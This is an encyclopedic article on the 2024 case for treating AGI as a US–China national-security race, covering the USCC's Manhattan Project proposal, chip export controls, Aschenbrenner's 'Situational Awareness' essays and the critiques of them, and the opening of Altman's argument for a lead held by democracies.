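# Artificial General Intelligence as a US–China National-Security Race: The 2024 Essays, the Commission's Manhattan Project Proposal and Their Effects

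## Background: the terms, the actors and US–China policy before June 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In 2024 several writers from the American AI industry argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China in building it. That November, an advisory commission of the US Congress proposed a government-funded programme to build AGI first, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Supporters believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a military and economic advantage that its rival cannot undo. Some critics think that such a race would harm even the winner, and others think that talking about a race helps to bring one about. Most of the terms used in this debate come from AI research, and much of the US policy was in place before the 2024 texts appeared.

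### Terms

AGI has no agreed test, and the 2024 texts define it differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI whose essays opened the debate in June 2024, meant a system able to do the work of an AI researcher. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for one that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This standard is much higher, so a date that is plausible for Aschenbrenner's AGI may be far too early for the Commission's.

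The commissioners' wording comes close to what most researchers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The usual account of how AGI might lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which do better research in turn, so that years of progress might fit into months. Whether this would happen is disputed, because even cleverer researchers may still need computing power and time for experiments. The dispute matters to the idea of a race because an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Without one, the country in second place may simply stay a little behind.

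Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers intend. Loss of control is the danger that a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A country could therefore build the most powerful system in the world before its rivals and still not win the race, because it might be unable to control the system.

### The commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed the law that gave China permanent normal trade relations. The commission's original focus was trade, which still shapes its mandate. According to its *Fact Sheet*, it has twelve members. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader choose three each, so each party's leaders choose half the members. Members serve two-year terms and can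 be reappointed.

The commission's *Charter*, the section of federal law that governs it, requires the members to send Congress a report by 1 December each year on how the economic relationship with China affects US national security. The report must cover eleven subjects, including weapons proliferation, Chinese military doctrine, cyber operations and the safety of imported food and drugs. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, but it fits under several of the subjects. The commissioners can hold hearings, take testimony and request information from the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. They must also recommend action to Congress, the president or both.

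The commissioners have no further powers, and their recommendations have no legal force. The statute does not require Congress to vote on them or respond to them. The 2024 report followed six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses and made 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration". The AGI programme came first among the ten that the commissioners marked as most important. All twelve commissioners, including appointees of both parties, voted to approve the report.

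### The original Manhattan Project

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that the uranium atom could split. The following August Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that German physicists were researching uranium. Roosevelt's government was slow to act. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a short history for the US Department of Energy, it gave only limited money at first and committed itself to a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor had brought the country into the war.

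The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. It employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, or tens of billions in today's dollars. Turnover was high enough that the historian Alex Wellerstein, in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, put the total number of workers at more than 500,000. Most Americans learned of the project only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

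The federal government built the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories on remote sites, partly for secrecy and partly for fear of an accident. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, the department still owns the federal property at most of the major sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington state and Los Alamos in New Mexico. After the war, Congress moved the project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which continued the government's monopoly on atomic research.

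The Manhattan Project had one kind of product, the atomic bomb. Nobody knew at the outset which method of making bomb fuel would work, so Groves funded both uranium and plutonium, and the scientists at Los Alamos designed a different bomb for each. The first test explosion, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, was an unmistakable success. By then Germany, whose research had prompted the first warnings, had been out of the war for ten weeks, and it had never come close to building a bomb.

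Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI adopt some of these features and omit others. In 2024 private companies were building the leading AI systems with private money and selling access to the public, and no single experiment could show that a system had become AGI the way the desert test showed that the bomb worked.

### How AI became a matter of US–China rivalry

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018).

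The fullest American response came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, separate from the USCC. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) listed among the other members Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. All three companies sell computing services to the government, so they may have had a commercial interest in the commission's spending proposals, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

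The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, sent to Congress in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. It recommended that Congress double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and that a White House council under the vice president direct technology strategy. It also advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems, and to coordinate with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work added that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and that federal spending would run to hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

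Much of this sounds like the race talk of 2024. Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", and they also called it a contest of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. But the members did not think of AI as one prize, writing that it is "not a single technology breakthrough" and that the race for supremacy in it is "not like the space race to the moon". The chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes a "constellation of technologies" that depends on talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and the work of integrating them. On that view, a country leads by staying strong in many areas over a long period and by using AI in its army, laboratories and firms. The members also wanted Washington to talk to its competitors about how AI might destabilise a crisis. Jodi Xu Klein reported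 in the *South China Morning Post* that they believed the United States could compete without ending joint AI research with China or cutting off all technology trade.

AGI received little attention. A January 2021 draft from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence included a paragraph on it, which described the necessary breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed" and encouraged the country to work toward more general systems as a long-term goal. A draft is weaker evidence than a final text, but it is a fair sign of how distant AGI seemed to a well-connected group of technologists less than four years before the USCC put it at the top of its list of recommendations.

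The Biden administration then went further on chips than the NSCAI had advised. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the NSCAI's work. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale" and aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also compared the $52 billion that Congress had just voted for the chip industry with the Manhattan Project, which the USCC would also invoke two years later, and said the new sum was more than the project's real cost. He was describing the size of the investment and did not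 propose a crash programme to build any particular system.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department turned the new aim into rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out two kinds of restriction:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or to supply parts for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also reached some goods that foreign firms made outside the United States.
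- Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, for instance logic chips with circuits in the 16- or 14-nanometre class or smaller. For factories under Chinese ownership the department would presume that the answer was no. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories with their work.

Officials justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, arguing that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. One of them, Thea Rozman Kendler, also mentioned China's ambition to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but neither she nor Sullivan spoke of AGI. In *Seismic Shift*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the package the most expansive export control action in decades and took its purpose to be to slow China's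 progress dramatically, "if not freeze" it. The department has revised the controls several times since. They came into force some twenty months before Aschenbrenner's essays, so the essays cannot have influenced the original decision to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### What was new in 2024

The rivalry and the language of winning were therefore well established by June 2024, but the goal changed. The NSCAI had wanted the United States to lead in AI as a whole, a position that a country can lose and regain. Aschenbrenner and then the USCC wanted it to reach a particular capability first. Researchers who worried about the dangers of AI had discussed races of this kind for years, but no official body had put one before Congress as its leading proposal on China.

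A race of that kind calls for different policies than general leadership does. If there is a finish line and whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage, it makes sense to invest heavily in a few companies and data centres, keep their methods secret and measure the gap with the rival in months. Without a finish line, the better investments may be those the NSCAI favoured, such as training engineers or getting government departments to use the tools they already have. Advocates of the two approaches can agree on the facts about China and still recommend different policies.

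In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed the concept in the 1990s, studied how such claims gain acceptance. Calling an issue securitised does not imply that the threat is unreal or exaggerated.

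John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. One state takes a step for its own safety, such as building a new weapon. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the purpose is defensive and arms in response. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry and does more, until both are less safe than when they started, even if neither ever meant to attack. The years after the Manhattan Project come close to this pattern. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted its own bomb and would not give up its veto over the authority's decisions. The Americans, who saw Soviet troops as a threat to Western Europe, refused to surrender their bombs without adequate controls. Fehner and Gosling describe the Cold War setting in amid this mutual suspicion. The fit is imperfect because Stalin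 wanted the bomb for more than reassurance. The security dilemma explains a race between two frightened states much better than a race in which one of them is set on domination, so the same doubt applies to using it for AI.

### Main events

From the first of the 2024 essays to the easing of chip controls in January 2026, the main dates are these:

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
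- July 2024: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls in the *Washington Post* for a US-led coalition to shape AI's future.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for a lead held by democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- October 2024: President Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- November 2024: The USCC recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
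- January 2025: The Biden administration issues a rule to limit exports of AI chips worldwide.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model close in ability to leading American ones.
- January 2025: President Trump, newly in office, orders a new AI policy aimed at American dominance.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*.
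- May 2025: The Commerce Department drops the worldwide chip rule.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*.
- July 2025: China proposes a global organisation for cooperation on AI.
- November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science that he compares to the Manhattan Project.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
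- January 2026: The Commerce Department begins to consider licences for those sales case by case.

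## Aschenbrenner's case that the United States must reach superintelligence first

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about the coming decade in AI. He had grown up in Germany, started at Columbia University at fifteen and worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

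OpenAI and Aschenbrenner give different reasons for his dismissal. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI could not stop foreign governments from stealing its work, and that managers told him the memo was a major reason for the dismissal (Transformer, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. The public accounts do not settle who is right, but the memo's subject, theft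 from American laboratories, became one of the main steps in his argument about China.

He was also starting an investment firm, which he described as "focused on AGI", with first investments from the tech founders and investors Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). Its strategy was to buy shares in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* warned in June 2024 that he was "not a disinterested party". That is fair, since the firm does better when other investors come to expect rapid progress. But his spokesperson told Goldman that almost all his own wealth was in the fund, which suggests that he believed what he wrote.

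### The argument for being first

Aschenbrenner makes the case for racing in two of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*. Both depend on his claims earlier in the series that AI may be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of such systems could then fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. He nevertheless wrote in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a short guide on his blog, that each essay should stand on its own.

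1. Superintelligence would compress decades of military research into years. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. He expects them to get through a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. Robots would build factories too, so the leading country could outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them.
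2. A lead of one to three years would then be decisive. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.
3. Nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind. Better sensors might find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage its forces, and factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile it could fire.
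4. China could compete, although it was behind in 2024. It could build more power stations and data centres than the United States, and it could steal the methods it lacked.
5. A dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Robot soldiers and police would obey one leader, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Dictatorships have always ended in the past, partly because they depended on people who could turn against them.
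6. The United States and its allies therefore have to get there first, and by a comfortable margin.

The argument depends most on its second step. The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap of 20 or 30 years can decide a war, but not that a short lead in AI would open such a gap. That depends on how much faster research becomes. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, and a one-year lead only about ten. Research would have to be faster still for a one-year lead to match the gap in the Gulf War. The leading country would also need to manufacture the new weapons in large numbers, which Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do.

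Aschenbrenner was more careful about this in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day the essays came out. He was fairly confident that two years of superintelligence, with robots already built, would give a Gulf War-style advantage, but less sure how easily that advantage would come earlier. He thought hacking, new bioweapons or the manipulation of enemy generals might be enough on their own, and he mentioned the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec Empire without an enormous technological advantage.

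The claim about nuclear weapons has less evidence behind it, because no country has ever lost its nuclear deterrent this way. The closest example he gives is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies intercepted. That is a great success against conventional warheads, but the three missiles that got through could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads, and few governments would start a war at that risk. A country would need near-perfect missile defence and the ability to find every hidden submarine at about the same time. The third step is therefore much more speculative than the second, even if the intelligence explosion happens as he expects.

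Aschenbrenner had more evidence for the fourth step. China had shown that it could make 7-nanometre chips, which were behind those of the leading manufacturers but on the same level as the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI. He estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and thought that China could afford the difference. He admitted that it was unclear how many such chips China could make. He thought electricity would matter more. The largest training cluster (the linked chips that train a single system) might need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than a fifth of US electricity production, and in the previous ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

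Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to have better algorithms, the methods that determine how much a system learns from a given amount of computing. He thought this advantage might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he believed Chinese spies could easily steal these algorithms, because the main ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call. They could also steal a finished system's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run a copy without training it themselves. He expected the laboratories to leak crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

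Aschenbrenner did not claim that China was trying to build AGI in 2024, and his evidence does not show that it was. He thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party noticed what was at stake. His case depends on a prediction that Beijing would react to the same events he expected to alarm Washington, such as AI systems that could do a software engineer's job. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions, but he thought its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of protest in Hong Kong, was reason enough not to risk letting it reach superintelligence first.

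The fifth step applies to any permanent dictatorship, not only a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner wrote that he wanted democracies to win because he did not know which values were right and thought free societies were more likely to find and correct their mistakes, not simply because "our values are better". A permanent dictatorship would end that process. The argument would apply equally to an American government that used superintelligence to make itself permanent, an objection Patel raised against The Project.

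### The healthy lead

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI, did not think being first was enough. He thought that during an intelligence explosion, developers would be training systems they could no longer fully understand. In his example, a team's safety measurements look ambiguous and its leaders want to postpone the next training run by three months, but then they receive an intelligence report that China has stolen their system and is racing ahead with it. He expected about a year of such decisions.

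Aschenbrenner argued that a country two months ahead of its rival would have no time to stop and would almost certainly keep going. A country two years ahead could give up part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months or by moving a large share of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. In a close race, each side would also be inventing new weapons so quickly that neither could be sure its deterrent still worked. He thought a narrow win would be a pyrrhic victory.

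This part of his case should appeal most to people who worry about loss of control, since it gives them a reason to want an American lead even if they care little about beating China. But he does not discuss how hard it would be to use that lead for safety. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, each month spent on safety carries an enormous strategic risk, and a government that believes the second step of his argument will be reluctant to take it. A two-year lead makes the choice easier but does not remove it. The leader would also need to know how far behind its rival was, which is hard when both are working in secret. Even a country that could use its lead for safety might not do so.

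The last use Aschenbrenner proposes for the American lead is a deal with China. Once both sides saw that the United States would win, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept limits on its own development and common safety rules. In the interview Aschenbrenner added an agreed ratio of computing power between the two countries, with AI systems helping to enforce it. China would have reason to accept because it would otherwise lose outright, and the United States would have reason to offer the deal because a desperate rival might attack.

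Patel doubted that the American promise would be credible. A country that can disarm its rival at will can also break its promise, and China would have to accept the deal knowing this. Aschenbrenner replied that AI would help with enforcement. That is possible, but it leaves open who would control the AI.

Aschenbrenner offered the history of nuclear weapons as proof that a leader can use its position to set rules for others. The United States did help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their not pursuing nuclear weapons. But it got no such agreement from the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had large arsenals and a shared interest in stopping anyone else from getting nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner might reply that the early American lead was never decisive. He told Patel that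 the Hiroshima bomb did about what firebombing could do, and that hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles changed war. That seems reasonable, but it leaves him without a historical case of a decisive lead that ended in a stable deal.

### Why he thought early arms control would fail

Aschenbrenner called it "fanciful" to hope that the two countries would avoid a dangerously close race by signing a treaty to slow down before either was far ahead. He compared such a treaty with the nuclear reductions that began in the 1980s, which took the superpowers from about 60,000 warheads towards 10,000. Those agreements were stable because cheating would have gained little. A country that secretly built another 10,000 warheads would still have faced destruction if it attacked, and so would a small state that built its first one.

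Aschenbrenner compared a treaty to stop just short of superintelligence to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first country to cheat would have the only bomb in the world. Either side could restart its research in secret, and if a three-month lead was enough to win, each would fear that the other was about to restart. He also pointed to Europe between the world wars, when Germany quickly built a modern air force while its neighbours had largely disarmed.

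Patel argued that early arms control could be enforced. A nuclear warhead can be hidden in a submarine or a mountain, but a 100-gigawatt data centre is visible from space and cannot move. Each side could watch the other's sites, measure their electricity use and destroy them with a cruise missile if it detected cheating. Aschenbrenner agreed that data centres were vulnerable but argued that a losing country would therefore be tempted to strike first. The United States might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done for West Berlin.

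Both can be right, since the same vulnerability makes cheating easier to punish and a surprise attack more attractive. His own later deal includes limits on computing power, so he cannot think verification is hopeless. He objects to an agreement between countries that are nearly level, and that objection depends on a fast intelligence explosion. If a secret restart gained the cheater a modest advantage over several years, the other side would have time to notice and respond, and AI agreements would look more like the arms control agreements of the 1980s. Someone who expects slower progress can therefore accept his whole account of nuclear arms control and still favour talks with China now.

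### The Project

Aschenbrenner thought private companies would not finish the race. He expected "some form of government AGI project", which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that officials would be slow to react and then move very quickly, as they had with Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. He thought the trigger might be AI that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American AI laboratories.

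Aschenbrenner expected the arrangement to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think it had to mean nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll. The leading AI companies and the large cloud providers would form a joint venture with the government, and the AI companies would merge their AGI work more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, under strict vetting and constant monitoring. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggested that the Senate confirm the most important officials, since almost nobody in Congress had known about the original Manhattan Project.

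Aschenbrenner gave three reasons for involving the government. He argued that companies could not protect their secrets from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. Because they were competing with one another, no company could safely slow down unless the rest did too, whereas a single project could choose to slow down and give up part of the national lead. He also did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what he thought would be the most powerful weapon in history. As he put it, OpenAI's unusual governance failed the first time anyone tested it, when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within days.

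The Project would have two circles of allies. The inner one follows the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner wanted it to include Britain for London-based Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea for their chipmaking; and other NATO members for their industry. The partners could also check each other's use of superintelligence. The outer circle follows Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the United States would not use it against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

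Aschenbrenner expected the companies in The Project to go back to selling civilian AI products once the most dangerous period was over. Boeing had similarly used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner, and private companies had built nuclear power stations after the government built the bomb. He also expected companies to go on releasing models about two years behind the best.

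Patel asked what would be gained by beating an authoritarian government if doing so meant putting the most important technology in the world under top-down government control. He argued that a president could abuse superintelligence as easily as a chief executive, and that nationalisation would be hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner replied that American courts, elections and military law had restrained the government for more than two centuries, even though the armed forces could already kill most of the population. He thought relying on a company without comparable restraints was much riskier. This is a fair point about companies, but weaker as a defence of The Project. The existing restraints work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and Aschenbrenner himself argued that AI would let dictators rule without their cooperation. He recognised this difficulty and proposed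 building AI systems that follow the constitution, but that would require solving the alignment problem, for which he wanted extra time.

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction of what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it. He also recommended starting early, writing that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and learn the subject. He called The Project the only sane choice. Evidence that a government will probably take control in an emergency does not show that it should start before one. He came close to accepting this in the interview, where he said that he did not expect nationalisation while the situation was still unclear.

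### The 2027 forecast

Critics first attacked Aschenbrenner's timeline. In the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He starts by comparing OpenAI's language models, rating GPT-2, released in 2019, about as able as a preschool child and GPT-4, released in 2023, about as able as a smart high-school student. Two trends had driven much of the improvement. The computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year.

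Four more years at that rate would give a factor of 10,000. He expected a factor of about 100,000, which would also require a training cluster near the top of his range, costing $100 billion or more. He believed this would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools, longer time to think and other ways to use abilities they already had.

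Kannegieter (2024) objected to almost every stage of Aschenbrenner's argument in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published that August by the legal and security site Lawfare. He thought comparing models with schoolchildren was misleading, because models wrote better verse than most teenagers but invented court cases, which no sensible teenager would do. He denied that language models could reason, pointing to the ARC puzzles, a nonverbal test of abstract thinking on which the best model had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also expected a shortage of good training data, since much human expertise has never been written down, and saw no solution to models making things up.

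Some of this now looks wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. Aschenbrenner had told Patel that models would improve greatly if developers could teach them to work on a problem for much longer, which he thought might take six months to three years. That autumn, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), o1's longest output was equivalent to about two days of concentrated human thought.

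Investment has also come closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than first seemed likely. Early in 2025, The New Atlantis compared the roughly $100 billion a year promised for Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI, with the trillion dollars a year it thought his forecast required. But Stargate was only one project, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, though not all of it for AI.

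That is good evidence for the forecast's claims about money and test scores. It is weaker evidence that AI will do all of a researcher's work, which includes choosing worthwhile problems and noticing when a result is wrong. In October 2026, the forecast period had more than a year left.

Kannegieter's more lasting point is that the right policy depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If it were three years away, governments might feel justified in nationalising laboratories or excluding foreign researchers. With ten more years, they could improve safety methods and build trust between countries, and those emergency measures might do more harm than good. He compared the danger of false urgency to the Cold War fears that helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

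Aschenbrenner accepts some of the objections to his case. He wrote that ordinary regulation may be right "in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", and that a shortage of data could halt progress if researchers found no way round it. He told Patel that the story in the essays was only the most likely one, and that safety tests at the companies were useful for finding out whether it was coming true. The remaining disagreement is about which mistake is worse. Aschenbrenner would rather prepare too early for an emergency than be unprepared when it comes. This argument is much more persuasive for cheap precautions such as better security than for a merger of the whole industry, which would be expensive and hard to undo.

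### The nuclear comparison

Aschenbrenner wrote that people in Washington would come to see AGI as "more like nukes than the internet". The Manhattan Project made a single kind of weapon in government factories, but most technologies that matter in war are not made this way. Armies need electricity, steel and computers, yet the United States has never closed off the whole electricity industry to keep it from an enemy. It buys these things on the open market and keeps secret the last few steps of turning them into weapons, such as the design of a stealth coating or the software that guides a missile.

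If AGI is a general input of this kind, the armed forces could buy it from private companies and protect only their own uses. Aschenbrenner's account of unhobbling gives this objection some support. He writes that a newly trained model has raw ability but does little useful work until someone gives it tools and the background to a particular job, and for a military user most of that background is already secret.

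He would probably answer that the extra steps are disappearing. He expected the AI of 2027 to be a "drop-in remote worker" that needed no more preparation than a new employee. Someone who stole the plans for a bomber would still have to build the factories, but the stolen weights of such a system could be copied many times and put to work wherever there were enough chips. Training the most advanced AI also resembles producing bomb fuel in that it needs large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. These points support protecting the data centres and the weights, but private owners could do that with government help, so they do not by themselves show that the companies have to merge.

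Patel also objected that nuclear power came about a decade after nuclear weapons, so civilians at first lost little when governments kept the technology to themselves. An AGI could do medical research as soon as it could design a drone, and each year of restriction might delay cures as well as weapons. Patel thought it would be like having a hundred million more people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, whom few governments would try to nationalise. Aschenbrenner replied that he would worry about a hundred million von Neumanns if they all arrived within a few years. Societies had adapted to tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons over decades, and he did not think they could adapt to a century of such inventions at once. This argument, like his argument about arms control, depends on the change being fast. If it takes decades, AGI may come to resemble electricity, however powerful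 it eventually becomes.

### Whether a government project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner believed that most people would find The Project obvious once they thought about it. Some months before the interview, Patel had raised the idea with policy specialists in Washington. They first told him that the law made nationalisation very difficult, but when he asked whether this would still be true of superintelligence, they supposed that the government would take it over.

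Their second answer helps Aschenbrenner only if officials recognise superintelligence in time. AI abilities might improve gradually, with no single event shocking enough to force a decision. Or they might improve so quickly that several companies and countries had similar systems before the government acted, in which case taking over one laboratory would achieve little. Aschenbrenner admits that the government will probably be late and clumsy, as it was at first with the atomic bomb. But by the time the bomb programme began in earnest, the country was at war and had no private atomic industry to merge or compensate.

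The claim that the government will get involved is also easier to defend because it is so loose. In the interview, Aschenbrenner listed nationalisation, a public-private partnership, a defence contract and a project that absorbs all the researchers as possible forms. Intelligence agencies might only run security at private laboratories. It is hard to imagine a government ignoring a weapon as powerful as the one he describes, so some form of involvement is very likely if he is right about superintelligence. But this general argument gives little support to the far more specific prediction of a single merged laboratory at a secret site by 2028.

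Aschenbrenner thought the more important uncertainty was whether The Project would be any good. He wrote that hardly anyone had considered who would run it, how the checks and balances would work or what would make it competent. His essays also leave most of those questions open.

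## Altman's and Amodei's case for a lead held by democracies

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the race. Within five months of his essays, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published their own arguments. Both wanted private companies to keep building the most advanced AI and democracies to hold the lead as a group, with the United States in front.

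### Altman's article

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and give others access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option", he wrote, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He thought the United States was ahead but might not stay ahead, and he cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to keep the medical and educational benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to share user data and develop new cyberweapons.

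Altman asked for four things, which he previewed in an interview with Axios (2024):

- Security: companies and the government should work together to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data.
- Infrastructure: the country needed many more data centres and power plants. Altman argued that early broadband networks had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
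- Commercial diplomacy: Washington should make its export controls and investment rules clear, including which chips, data and code other countries may keep in their data centres.
- Global governance: the world needed a body to set norms for AI. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, or ICANN, the organisation that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet names and addresses.

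The IAEA and ICANN do different jobs. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union was a member from the start. An AI equivalent of the IAEA would be of little use without China, which fits badly with Altman's claim that there is "no third option". ICANN keeps a technical system running and does not carry out inspections. Since Altman would have accepted either model, it is hard to tell whether he wanted an agreement with China or a set of standards for the American side. He was also vague about what other countries would have to do in return for access to AI.

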